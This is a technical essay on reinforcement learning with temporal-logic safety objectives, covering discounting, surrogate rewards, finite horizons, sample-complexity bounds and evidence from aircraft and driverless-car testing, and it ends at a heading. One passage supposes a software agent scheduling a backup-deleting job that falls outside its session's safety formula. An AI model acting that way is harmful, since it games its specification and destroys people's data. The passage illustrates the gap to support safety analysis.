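Discounted reward and temporal logic can select very different policies, as well as giving different scores. In a three-state example, a robot stands on a riverbank, across the river from a flag. If it jumps, it lands at the flag with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls into the water, where it stays. If it waits, a ferry comes at each step with probability 0.001 and always takes it to the flag. The task is F goal. Waiting until the ferry comes succeeds with probability 1, and jumping succeeds with probability 0.2.

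Under discounting, the score for arriving at step t is again γᵗ. Jumping therefore scores 0.2γ, and waiting scores pγ/(1 − (1 − p)γ), where p is the probability that the ferry comes at each step.

| Policy | Probability of reaching the flag | Score with γ = 0.99 | Score with γ = 0.999 | Score with γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Wait for the ferry | 1 | 0.090 | 0.500 | 0.909 |

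With γ = 0.99, the policy that maximizes the reward is to jump, which fails four times out of five. Raising γ above about 0.996 corrects this. But if the ferry comes with probability 0.00001, γ has to be above about 0.99996, and for every γ below 1, the robot will jump if the ferry is rare enough.

Penalizing the robot for falling in can make it wait even when jumping is the only way to reach the flag. Suppose the penalty for each step in the water is as large as the reward for each step at the flag. With γ = 0.99, jumping then scores about −0.59, so the robot waits for the ferry. If the ferry has stopped running, the robot still prefers to wait forever, because waiting scores 0.

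Choosing different rewards would not solve the problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of reachability into discounted reward preserves the best policies if it is made without knowing the transition probabilities. Their proof uses an environment with four states, but the river example also works. Suppose the best policies under some reward scheme are always best for F goal, where γ is any value below 1 and the rewards may depend on the robot's entire history. When there is no ferry, the scheme must give waiting forever a lower score than some policy that jumps. Discounting makes the scores depend almost entirely on a limited number of early steps, and a sufficiently rare ferry almost never comes during those steps. For some small positive p, the scores therefore change too little to close the gap, and waiting forever still scores lower. But waiting now succeeds with probability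 1, so the formula ranks it first. A similar proof works for safety formulas.

As with the pond button, the result under the formula jumps as soon as p is positive. The discounted score of waiting barely changes, because only a limited number of steps matter and small errors in the probabilities have little time to accumulate. Under G safe or F goal, those errors can accumulate forever.

More elaborate translations, which change the environment as well as the objective, also fail because of this difference. For example, a learner can pair each tile with a state of an automaton without knowing the probabilities. Alur and colleagues consider all translations that take at most one real step for each step in the altered environment. They prove that none can turn G safe into a discounted reward for which every sufficiently good policy is also near-optimal for the formula.

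Their proof assumes such a construction exists and applies it to two environments whose probabilities differ by a tiny amount. The altered environments then differ by equally little, so the best policy in one is nearly best in the other. Translated back, that policy would be best for G safe in one original environment and nearly best in the other. But this is impossible in the earlier example of non-robustness, however close the two environments are. The result extends to constructions that take any bounded number of real steps at a time. Alur and colleagues left open whether an unbounded number would help, and noted that such a construction might be very slow to simulate.

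### Objectives that approach the formula

Surrogate objectives are the usual compromise. The version by Bozkurt and colleagues starts from an automaton for the formula. A run satisfies the formula if it can visit the automaton's accepting states infinitely often. Each visit gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts later rewards by γ₁. Every other step gives no reward and discounts later rewards by γ₂. A run with infinitely many visits scores close to 1 if γ₂ is close enough to 1, while a run with only k visits scores at most 1 − γ₁ᵏ, which tends to 0 as γ₁ approaches 1.

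For fixed γ₁ and γ₂, this objective is computable, and Yang and colleagues prove that it is PAC-learnable. But it is not equivalent to the formula. With γ₁ = 0.99, a robot that stays at the flag for 1,000 steps and then leaves forever violates G F goal but scores 0.99996 on the surrogate.

Bozkurt and colleagues do prove that, for each environment and formula, a high enough setting makes the best policy for the surrogate also best for the formula. How high it must be depends on the transition probabilities, as in the river example. On the task F goal, a run that reaches the flag at step t has a surrogate score of γ₂ᵗ, so the table above already contains the surrogate's scores. For the robot to wait, 1 − γ₂ has to be less than about 4p. Each ferry has a high enough value of γ₂, but no value below 1 is high enough for every ferry, and a learner that doesn't know how often the ferry comes can't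 tell whether its value is high enough.

The surrogate by Hahn and colleagues has the same difficulty with a different parameter, λ. Whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state, the altered environment ends the run with probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises the probability that the run ends this way. Alur and colleagues report that the λ needed again depends on the transition probabilities, and that in practice people set a large default. Yang and colleagues say that their learnability proof extends to this approach. That seems doubtful for the version that Alur and colleagues describe, which has no discount between visits to accepting states. A run that first reaches an accepting state after a billion steps, and then keeps returning forever, would still score 1. No fixed number of initial steps would therefore nearly determine the score, and the two-button argument would apply.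 For the proof to extend, the surrogate would have to discount the wait for visits, as Bozkurt and colleagues do with γ₂.

Designing a surrogate with the right limit has proved error-prone. Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the earliest scheme, by Sadigh and colleagues. They also showed that a simpler scheme, which gives a fixed reward at every accepting state, does not always select the best policy when the discount factor is below 1.

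In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) gives two reasons why existing methods with optimality guarantees are impractical: it is unclear how to choose the parameters on which optimality depends, and the methods need too many samples. These problems are connected. A user who expects a rare ferry has to choose γ₂ so that 1 − γ₂ is below about 4p. Since the sample budget grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ₂), it then grows in proportion to 1/p, as it did for the formula. A user who keeps γ₂ = 0.99 has a modest budget and a valid guarantee, but if ε is small, that guarantee means the robot on the riverbank will almost certainly jump.

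## Does a finite horizon remove the problem?

Discounting makes an objective learnable by giving late events less weight. A deadline gives events after step H no weight, so "never touch water" becomes "don't touch water in the next H steps". This new formula is finitary, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it.

### The case that it does

One objection is that the theorem is a technical artifact, because LTL formulas describe infinite runs by convention, while robots wear out and contracts expire. On this view, if every deployment ends, a designer loses nothing by giving up a guarantee without a time limit. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, provide the starting point of this argument for reinforcement learning in general. They argue that fixed-horizon models often suit agents that work for a fixed or bounded period,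 such as those that tutor students for an exam or handle customer service requests, better than infinite-horizon models do.

Once H is fixed, the learner can turn the formula into a reward and use an algorithm whose sample budget is known in advance. Rare transitions also stop being a problem, because an event that has probability p at each step happens within H steps with probability at most Hp. With H = 1,000, a learner can treat events with p below 0.00001 as impossible and misjudge the satisfaction probability of any policy by at most 0.01. In the two-button example, a budget of a million presses was not enough when p = 0.0000001. The learner still can't tell the buttons apart, but it no longer needs to, because a robot that presses the pond button for all 1,000 steps stays dry with probability 0.9999.

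A deadline also restores the robustness that Alur and colleagues found lacking in safety specifications. If the learner's model is wrong about each step with probability at most η, its estimate of the probability that a policy satisfies the specification over H steps is off by at most Hη. More accurate models therefore lead to better policies, which is not true of G safe without a deadline.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Dann and Brunskill wrote about rewards, not logic. Yang and colleagues list finitary objectives first among their ways forward, but they don't call their theorem unimportant. They describe the intractability as undesirable in traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles, where people need strong guarantees.

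Some researchers used finite horizons before the theorem was proved. Yang mentions Bounded LTL, by Henriques and colleagues, in which a bounded prefix of the run always determines whether the formula holds, and a task language by Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani for runs of a fixed length H. Every formula in these languages is equivalent to a finitary LTL formula, usually a much longer one. Yang also notes that the environment may stop after H steps, or the user may write H into the specification while the world goes on. Yang regards this difference as only conceptual, which is right for learnability, since the learner faces the same problem either way. But the difference matters for safety, because the robot has a step H + 1 only in the second case.

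### Finite is not the same as bounded

The best-known logic for runs that end is linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a variant of LTL with the same syntax, interpreted over finite sequences. In LTLf, `G safe` means that every step, including the last, is safe, `F goal` means that the robot reaches the goal by the last step, and `X a` is false at the last step because no step follows it.

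LTLf assumes that a run ends, but not that it ends by any particular time. Suppose the robot in front of the two buttons can end its run at any time and must reach the flag first. Every successful run is now finite. But the robot can wait as long as it needs to, so the best satisfaction probability is still 1 and the original lower bound still applies. The formula becomes learnable only with a maximum run length.

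For the same reason, the argument above needs a stronger premise than "every deployment ends." Suppose the robot breaks down at each step with some unknown probability θ, after which it can no longer fall into the pond. Its working life is then always finite. If θ equals p, a button works before the robot breaks down about half the time, so the choice of button matters a lot. But the learner may need about 1/p presses to tell the buttons apart, and p can be arbitrarily small. A finite lifetime helps only if we can bound it in advance or enforce a bound by switching the robot off.

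De Giacomo and colleagues use LTLf differently, as part of an extended logic called LTLf+. In LTLf+, LTLf formulas serve as the tests on a run's beginnings that defined the classes in the first section's table. LTLf+ can express exactly what LTL can, so the impossibility theorem applies to it too. Its computational advantage is that LTLf formulas translate into ordinary finite automata. Methods for infinite runs usually have to build a deterministic automaton over infinite sequences, which De Giacomo and colleagues call a notorious bottleneck. The translation from LTLf can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but it is only singly exponential for PPLTL, a related logic whose operators look back from the latest step. Their method computes the best policy for a known MDP, so it doesn't involve learning.

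De Giacomo and different co-authors do use LTLf for learning. Their "restraining bolts" pair LTLf formulas with rewards, and the agent collects a formula's reward whenever the run so far satisfies that formula. The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Yang classes this objective as LTL-like and not finitary, because maximising the sum is not the same as maximising the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Late steps have limited influence here because of the discounting, not because the runs are finite.

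### What a deadline costs in samples

For the general finite-horizon problem, in which the agent collects a reward of up to 1 at every step, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that finds an ε-optimal policy within about

|S||A|H³/ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. An episode is a run of H steps, after which the environment resets, so this makes |S||A|H⁴/ε² individual steps. No algorithm can improve on this rate for all environments, even with a generative model. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, calls it the sharpest known PAC bound in reinforcement learning.

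Taken at face value, the bound is discouraging. With three states, two actions, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it comes to 6 × 10¹⁶ steps, which would take about two years at a billion steps per second. Raising H to 1,000,000 would increase the time to about two trillion years.

Formulas are an easier case than this. Two of the three powers of H arise because the total reward can reach H, which makes an error of ε a much smaller fraction of the total than when the total is at most 1. The third arises because Zhang and colleagues let the transition probabilities change from step to step, so the learner must estimate H sets of them. But a formula gives a total reward of at most 1, and the probabilities in the robot's grid never change.

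Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, study exactly these conditions, with a total reward of at most 1 and fixed probabilities. They prove that the number of episodes need not depend on H at all. Their algorithm needs at most

(|S||A|)^O(|S|) · log(1/δ)/ε⁵

episodes. The exponent makes this enormous for all but the smallest environments. With a generative model they reduce it to the order of |S|⁶|A|⁴ log(1/δ)/ε³ batches of H samples each, and they say openly that they tried to get only the dependence on H right. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) pursues the same independence of H with an efficient algorithm, and points out that a cap on the total, unlike a cap on each step's reward, allows for "spiky" rewards. A logical objective is the extreme case, since the whole reward depends on one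 event.

The theorem by Li and colleagues is about maximising a reward, but it can also be used for avoidance. Their method estimates the value of every policy at once to within ε, so we can give a reward of 1 for entering the water and choose the policy with the lowest estimated value.

The number of episodes is "independent of H", but each episode lasts H steps, so the number of steps still grows in proportion to H. |S| can also grow with H, depending on how one sets up the problem, because it counts pairs of a tile and whatever the learner must remember. For the 15-step task, Yang describes a construction whose states are whole sequences of 15 tiles, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ states on a grid of nine tiles. An automaton that remembers only whether the robot has got wet and whether it has reached the flag leaves at most 27 pairs, provided the algorithm tracks the time separately.

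All of these bounds are for environments small enough to list state by state. In larger ones, a learner needs some structure to generalise from. Steier reports a bound of about d³H⁴/ε² episodes if the rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, and warns that applying it to arbitrary features of a deep network can produce misleading confidence. So for an agent that works from camera images, a deadline removes one obstacle to a guarantee, but the agent still needs suitable structure to generalise from.

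### The two buttons with a deadline

Upper bounds show what some algorithm needs at worst. Rerunning the impossibility proof with the task "stay out of the pond for H steps" shows how a deadline affects it. The version below adapts the argument by Yang and colleagues and is not a published theorem.

The two environments and the probabilities xₜ are the same as before, with button 1 leading to the flag in M₁ and to the pond in M₂. Always pressing the flag button keeps the robot dry with certainty, so the best satisfaction probability is again 1 in both. A policy fails in M₁ if the first working press comes within H steps and is on button 2, and in M₂ if it is on button 1. The two failure probabilities are

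F₁ = Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ · (1 − xₜ) and F₂ = Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ · xₜ,

where the sums now stop at t = H. Together they come to 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ, the probability that any press works before the deadline.

An ε-optimal policy can fail with probability at most ε. If 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ is greater than 2ε, no policy is ε-optimal in both environments, and the rest of the old argument goes through, with its bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. But p can no longer be as small as we like. It has to stay above roughly 2ε/H, because otherwise the choice of button makes too little difference. Putting the smallest permitted p into the bound gives

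N ≥ H · ln(1/(2δ)) / ln(1/(1 − 2ε)), or about H · ln(1/(2δ)) / (2ε) for small ε.

With δ = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| Horizon H | Tolerated shortfall ε | Samples needed, at least | The same in runs of length H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 114,000 | 114 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 114 million | 114 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1.15 billion | 1.15 million |

The objective "reach the flag within H steps" has the same bound. Its best possible satisfaction probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to that number, and so do its two shortfalls from the best possible probability.

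The linear growth in H agrees with what Li and colleagues call a well-known fact, that any algorithm needs at least on the order of H samples to find a near-optimal policy. For this pair of environments, the bound is close to the number of samples needed. Suppose H = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and a learner presses one button about 148,000 times. If a press works, the learner knows which environment it is in. If none does, it outputs the policy that tosses a coin before every press. When 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ is at most 2ε, this policy fails with probability at most ε in either environment. When 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ is larger than 2ε, the probability that none of the 148,000 presses works is below 0.05. The same number of presses is therefore enough for every p.

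Finitary objectives do escape the theorem, because they have a deadline. But the number of samples needed is still inversely proportional to the probability of the rare event. The deadline only lets the learner ignore events with probability below about 2ε/H. A designer who wants a long horizon and a small ε still has to learn about events nearly as rare as those in the original proof.

The bound grows with 1/ε, whereas the general bounds grow with 1/ε² or faster. This is because a perfectly safe policy exists here, so a single accident shows that the robot did something wrong. If the best policy also has occasional accidents, the learner has to compare two accident rates, which takes many more observations when the rates are close. Zhang and colleagues have a bound that reflects this. It applies when the agent receives penalties, such as 1 for each accident, and it depends on the best policy's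 expected penalty. If that is zero, the learner's total number of accidents stays below about |S||A|H², however many episodes it trains for, so its average per episode falls below ε after about |S||A|H²/ε episodes.

### Small risks add up

A guarantee over H steps covers only one episode, but most systems run for many. Suppose some policy could do the task perfectly, the designer accepts ε = 0.001, and the learned policy has an accident with exactly that probability in each episode. Over 1,000 independent episodes, whether one robot runs them all or 1,000 robots run one each, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

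Lowering the probability for the whole series to 1 per cent requires an ε of about 0.00001 per episode. With H = 1,000, the formula above gives a minimum of about 115 million samples. Treating the 1,000 episodes as a single run of a million steps with ε = 0.01 takes 114 million. The two figures nearly agree because the bound depends only on the ratio of H to ε. Cutting a long deployment into short episodes therefore reduces the number of samples needed for each episode's guarantee, but not the number needed for the same overall risk.

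The other parameter, δ, does not accumulate in this way, because it bounds the chance that training fails. If training succeeds, the policy is good in every episode, and if it fails, the policy may be bad in all of them. But δ does add up over separate training runs, so a company that trains 100 systems with δ = 0.05 should expect up to five of them to miss the standard.

How much the 63 per cent matters depends on the accident. If the robot only gets wet and somebody dries it off, one accident in 1,000 episodes may be acceptable. The probability of at least one accident is the right measure when a single accident would end the series, for instance because it destroys the robot or kills someone.

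### What happens at step H + 1

Even when the risk per episode is tiny, a deadline can lead the agent to prefer a disaster that comes late. Suppose a robot can reach either of two flags. One is on a raft, which the robot can board in one step but never leave, and which sinks 1,000 steps later. The other is at the end of an icy path, where the robot slips into the water with probability 0.1 on the way but is safe once it arrives. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the probability of satisfying "reach a flag and stay dry" is 1 on the raft and 0.9 on the path, so the best policy is to board the raft. Under the original formula, F flag ∧ G ¬water, which has no deadline, the raft's satisfaction probability is 0.

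A learner with a PAC guarantee would reliably find the raft, and more samples would make this more likely. The problem is the objective, which by design gives no weight to the sinking. Even when a late disaster brings no advantage, an objective that stops at H does not protect against one. If the task is only to stay dry for 1,000 steps, the raft and the shore both have a satisfaction probability of 1, and the learner may return either policy.

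A common response is to have the robot plan for the next 1,000 steps, take the first action and then plan again at every step, so that it never reaches the end of its horizon. This doesn't help with the raft. From the shore, the robot foresees 1,000 dry steps on board. One step later, it foresees the sinking but can no longer get off. The same problem arises with any fixed lookahead, because some traps take longer than that to cause harm.

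The standard remedy in control engineering is to require the robot to stay dry for H steps and finish in a terminal safe set, a set of states from which it can stay safe from then on. The objective still depends only on the first H steps, so it remains finitary and learnable. The new requirement also fixes the raft example. No state on the raft belongs to the set, so the best policy is now to take the icy path.

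Given a model of the environment, a simple procedure finds the largest such set:

1. Start with all the dry tiles.
2. Delete every tile on which no action is certain to lead to a tile that is still in the set.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose a robot moves along five tiles in a row, A to E, with water beyond E. On D and E, a current always carries it one tile closer to the water. On A, B and C, it can stand still. The procedure deletes E first, then D, because every action on D leads to E. It then stops, leaving A, B and C as the terminal safe set. A robot on D at step H has stayed dry for H steps but will be in the water two steps later.

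Once the robot is in the set, it can follow any policy that picks only actions the procedure approved. De Giacomo and colleagues recall the corresponding result for MDPs, which concerns end components. An end component is a group of states with actions that connect them to each other and never lead out of the group. From any state in it, a policy can remain there forever while visiting every part of it. The finite guarantee therefore extends to the whole future. If, with probability at least V* − ε, the robot stays dry for H steps and ends in the set, it stays dry forever with at least that probability. The risk also stops accumulating, because the robot takes it only once.

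However, the procedure needs to know which transitions have probability zero. Suppose a robot standing still on C drifts to D once in a million steps. C then fails the test, and the procedure deletes it. If the same kind of drift affects A and B, the procedure deletes them too, and the set is empty. As with the pond button, no number of samples can rule out such drift. The terminal set therefore brings back the question that the deadline was supposed to remove, whether the robot can stay safe without a time limit, but in a smaller and often much better understood part of the environment.

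In practice, this can be a very good trade. A designer can know from mechanics and the dock's construction that a docked robot has no power and can't move, without learning it from samples. A weaker version of the remedy works when the designer knows only that the robot drifts out of the set with probability at most q per step. The risk over L further steps is then at most qL, so the set can be relied on for a limited time. With q = 0.000000001, a million steps add a risk of no more than 0.001. The designer still needs a source for the upper limit on q.

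### Who chooses H, and how

Sometimes the task sets the horizon, as when a tutoring agent's work ends with the exam. In other cases, the designer can use the machine's service life or the time until its next inspection. Inspections are attractive because they allow a short horizon. If an inspector comes every 1,000 steps, the states that the inspector can repair serve as the terminal safe set. But this requires knowing that the inspector would notice the damage and could reverse it. An inspector who finds the robot dry on a raft, for example, may see nothing wrong.

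The horizon grows as AI agents take on longer tasks with less supervision. A software agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 2,880 steps in an eight-hour day and about 3.2 million in a year of uninterrupted operation. If 1,000 copies run for a year, and the designer wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any serious accident among them, the relevant horizon is 3.2 billion steps. By the two-button bound, learning could then require about 360 billion samples, or 114,000 years of experience for a single copy.

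The conversion into years does not depend on the length of a step. If a designer counts ten actions as one step, H becomes ten times smaller, but each step is about ten times as likely to contain the rare event. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs experience equal to 114 times the period that the guarantee covers. For a one-day task, that is less than four months of experience, which a company could gather in a few hours by running many copies in parallel. The feasible guarantees are therefore those for short tasks, and a designer with little data has a reason to choose a small H.

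A short horizon can miss harm caused by a software agent, because the effects of the agent's work easily outlast its task. The agent can schedule a job that deletes the backups next month, or change a setting that causes trouble only when another program restarts. Scheduling the deletion would satisfy the formula "no data loss during the session", but the data would still be lost later. A designer could define the terminal set to exclude such states, but the definition would have to cover the state of every system the agent can affect, not only the agent's own.

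To be useful for safety, H has to exceed the longest delay between an action and the harm it can cause, unless a terminal set covers the steps after H. In the raft example that delay is 1,000 steps, and a horizon of 1,001 would have made the robot take the path. Like p, the delay is a property of the environment that the learner doesn't know. The learner can't discover it from training runs that stop at a horizon of 1,000 steps, because the raft never sinks in them.

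## What can be concluded about a catastrophe that has never been observed?

The sinking of the raft stays hidden because training stops too early. A rare accident can stay hidden even in runs that are long enough, because it has not happened yet. This suggests reading the theorem as an instance of a general fact about evidence, rather than as an artifact. A record without accidents limits how probable an accident can be, but no such record, however long, shows that an accident is impossible.

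Yang and colleagues give a similar intuition for their proof, that finitely many interactions cannot identify an environment's dynamics perfectly. The broader claim that the same difficulty affects all evidence about rare catastrophes is a reconstruction, based mainly on engineers' writing about aircraft software and driverless cars, not learning agents.

### Three divided by N

Suppose that each trial ends in an accident with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of N trials without an accident is then (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is large, such a clean record would be surprising. Let us rule out every value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives solves

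(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, or N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a catastrophe, the bound is 0.3 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million such trials, or 4.6 million at 99 per cent confidence.

The confidence level is a property of the test, not the probability that a particular system's accident rate is below 3/N. A system with a rate above 3/N passes at most one time in twenty. But if a company tests 100 systems that all have a rate of exactly 3/N, about five will pass. A clean record is also compatible with an accident rate of zero, however large N is.

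The two-button proof uses the same expression, but for δ = 0.05 and p = 0.000001 it gave a minimum of 2.3 million samples, compared with 3 million from the rule of three. The minimum is lower because a learner that has seen no catastrophe still guesses the right button half the time. Its probability of seeing none can therefore be as high as 0.1, while the rule of three allows only 0.05.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

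A much-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, though formally it excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure.

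Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would therefore take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A single failure is also too few for a good estimate.

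Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program that failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough for a system that handles ten inputs a second. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs are the ones that cause failures least often.

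Redundancy lets engineers calculate a failure rate too low to measure, but only if they assume that failures are independent, which is also a claim about events too rare to observe. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If each version errs once in a million executions, and the errors are independent, two versions err together only about three times in 10¹² executions. Engineers can measure the first rate and calculate the second from it. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that independence would put the rate of joint failures at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing has about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who then conclude that the versions are independent will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

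Where joint failures are common enough to count, experiments have contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute a model of joint failure but can never confirm one for ultra-reliable software.

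Littlewood and Strigini reached similar conclusions with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it. An observer with no prior knowledge who sees t₀ hours without a failure should assign the probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

to surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next 9,000. To have an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, one needs 10⁹ clean hours. The calculation agrees with the rule of three, since the same observer is 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 3/t₀. A prior belief can shorten the test, but only if it is nearly as strong as the desired conclusion. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median of a million hours and tests for only 1,000 has to believe in the million from the start.

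Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reconsidered their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still thought its basic message valid, although faster computers had made it possible to simulate much longer tests. With that much testing, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment reproduces real use and recognises every wrong output. They also clarified that each kind of evidence has a limit that depends on the system and the budget, not a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as some readers had thought. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, a hundred times less often than its predecessor 20 years earlier.

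Standards have not resolved the conflict. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while another part says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The best-known figures for driverless cars come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report. Its benchmark is the death rate on American roads in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Cars that do have accidents need many more miles, and testing for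 more common events takes far fewer, as the following table shows.

| What the test should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than that of human drivers, if it really is 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

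The last row also requires that the test detect the improvement four times out of five. If the improvement is only 5 per cent, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths before the cars went on sale.

One response was to add knowledge from before the road test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed a variant of conservative Bayesian inference, which uses prior beliefs about a design and avoids optimistic assumptions about whatever those beliefs leave open. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the approach to the RAND figures. Under its assumed prior, 69 million miles without a death support the claim that needed 275 million miles in RAND's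 calculation. This reduction depends on a test without deaths. If 43 people die during the test, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

Companies have since accumulated the miles by putting the cars into service. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271 million miles up to June 2026 and had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers, by the company's own count (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries per mile (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). This fits Kalra and Paddock's calculation, since 50 million miles is ample for detecting so large a difference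 in injuries.

At the 2013 rate, however, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95 per cent standard. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because, as Quartz (2026) notes, the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

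### When the agent produces its own record

These calculations assume that test conditions resemble those in later use. That assumption is harder to defend for a learning agent, because its choices determine which situations it encounters.

Suppose a robot usually walks across a field but takes a narrow ledge in one of every 10,000 episodes. If it completes a million episodes without an accident, the rule of three puts its accident rate at no more than three in a million. But it has been on the ledge only about 100 times, so its probability of falling from the ledge could still be as high as 3 per cent. If someone then fences off the field and the robot has to take the ledge in one of every ten episodes, its accident rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent. That is 1,000 times the earlier bound, even though neither the robot nor the ledge has changed.

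The better an agent avoids dangerous situations, the less its record shows about what would happen in them. A beginner that wanders onto a ledge every day provides more information about ledges than an expert that never does. The expert is safer while conditions stay the same, but the evidence for its safety covers only the situations it visits.

Learning also changes the policy, so trials with an old policy may not count as evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem for repaired software, where a repair can introduce a new fault that increases the failure rate by any amount. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one, engineers have to run it for a long time without a failure. Waymo kept updating its software during 51 months of road tests, so Zhao and colleagues fitted models of reliability growth to the data.

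A learner in a small MDP can do better than this by collecting evidence about transitions instead of policies. Suppose a grid has nine tiles and five actions, which gives 45 tile-action pairs, and the learner can sample any of them. To be 95 per cent sure of all 45 bounds at once, it has to allow each a 0.05/45 chance of error, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 6.8. If it samples each pair 6.8 million times, or about 306 million times altogether, and never enters water, it can bound the probability of entering water at one in a million for every pair. Any policy that uses only these pairs then has a risk of at most 0.001 over 1,000 steps, even if nobody has tried it. This works because the learner has a complete list of situations and can put itself into each of them. Neither condition holds for a car in traffic or an agent on the internet.

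A learner's ability to put itself into any situation matters most when some transitions are irreversible. Suppose a robot faces two closed doors, with a flag behind one and a pit behind the other. The doors always open, so no event is rare. The robot cannot leave a room it has entered, and nobody will put it back at the start. If it opens door 1 with probability x, it succeeds with probability x in the environment where the flag is behind door 1 and 1 − x in the other. In one of the two environments it therefore fails with probability at least 1/2, whatever its algorithm and however long it runs. If it faces ten such choices in a row, there is some arrangement of the flags and pits in which it succeeds with probability at most 1/2¹⁰, or less than 0.1 per cent.

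A learner that can restart needs only one attempt per choice to find out which door is right. Yang and colleagues' impossibility result holds even when such restarts are allowed, so irreversibility is a further problem. Some other analyses assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps (states from which it cannot recover). Others compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. By that measure, a robot that has fallen into the pit counts as optimal, because no policy does better from there.

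If the robot only has to avoid the pit and is allowed to stay where it is, the doors pose no danger. Once its task requires going through a door, the robot needs information that it can't get by trying, for example from a person who knows the building or from a shield, a component that blocks actions that could lead to a violation.

Irreversible accidents can also disappear from the data. Suppose engineers send out 1,000 robots, and ten fall into pits while 990 return with clean logs. An engineer who reads only those logs and applies the rule of three gets an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, although the real rate of loss was 1 per cent. Comparing the number of robots sent out with the number that returned would reveal the losses. That check doesn't help if one accident would end the whole series, because anyone still able to examine the series will find no accidents in it.

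### Estimating the unseen tail

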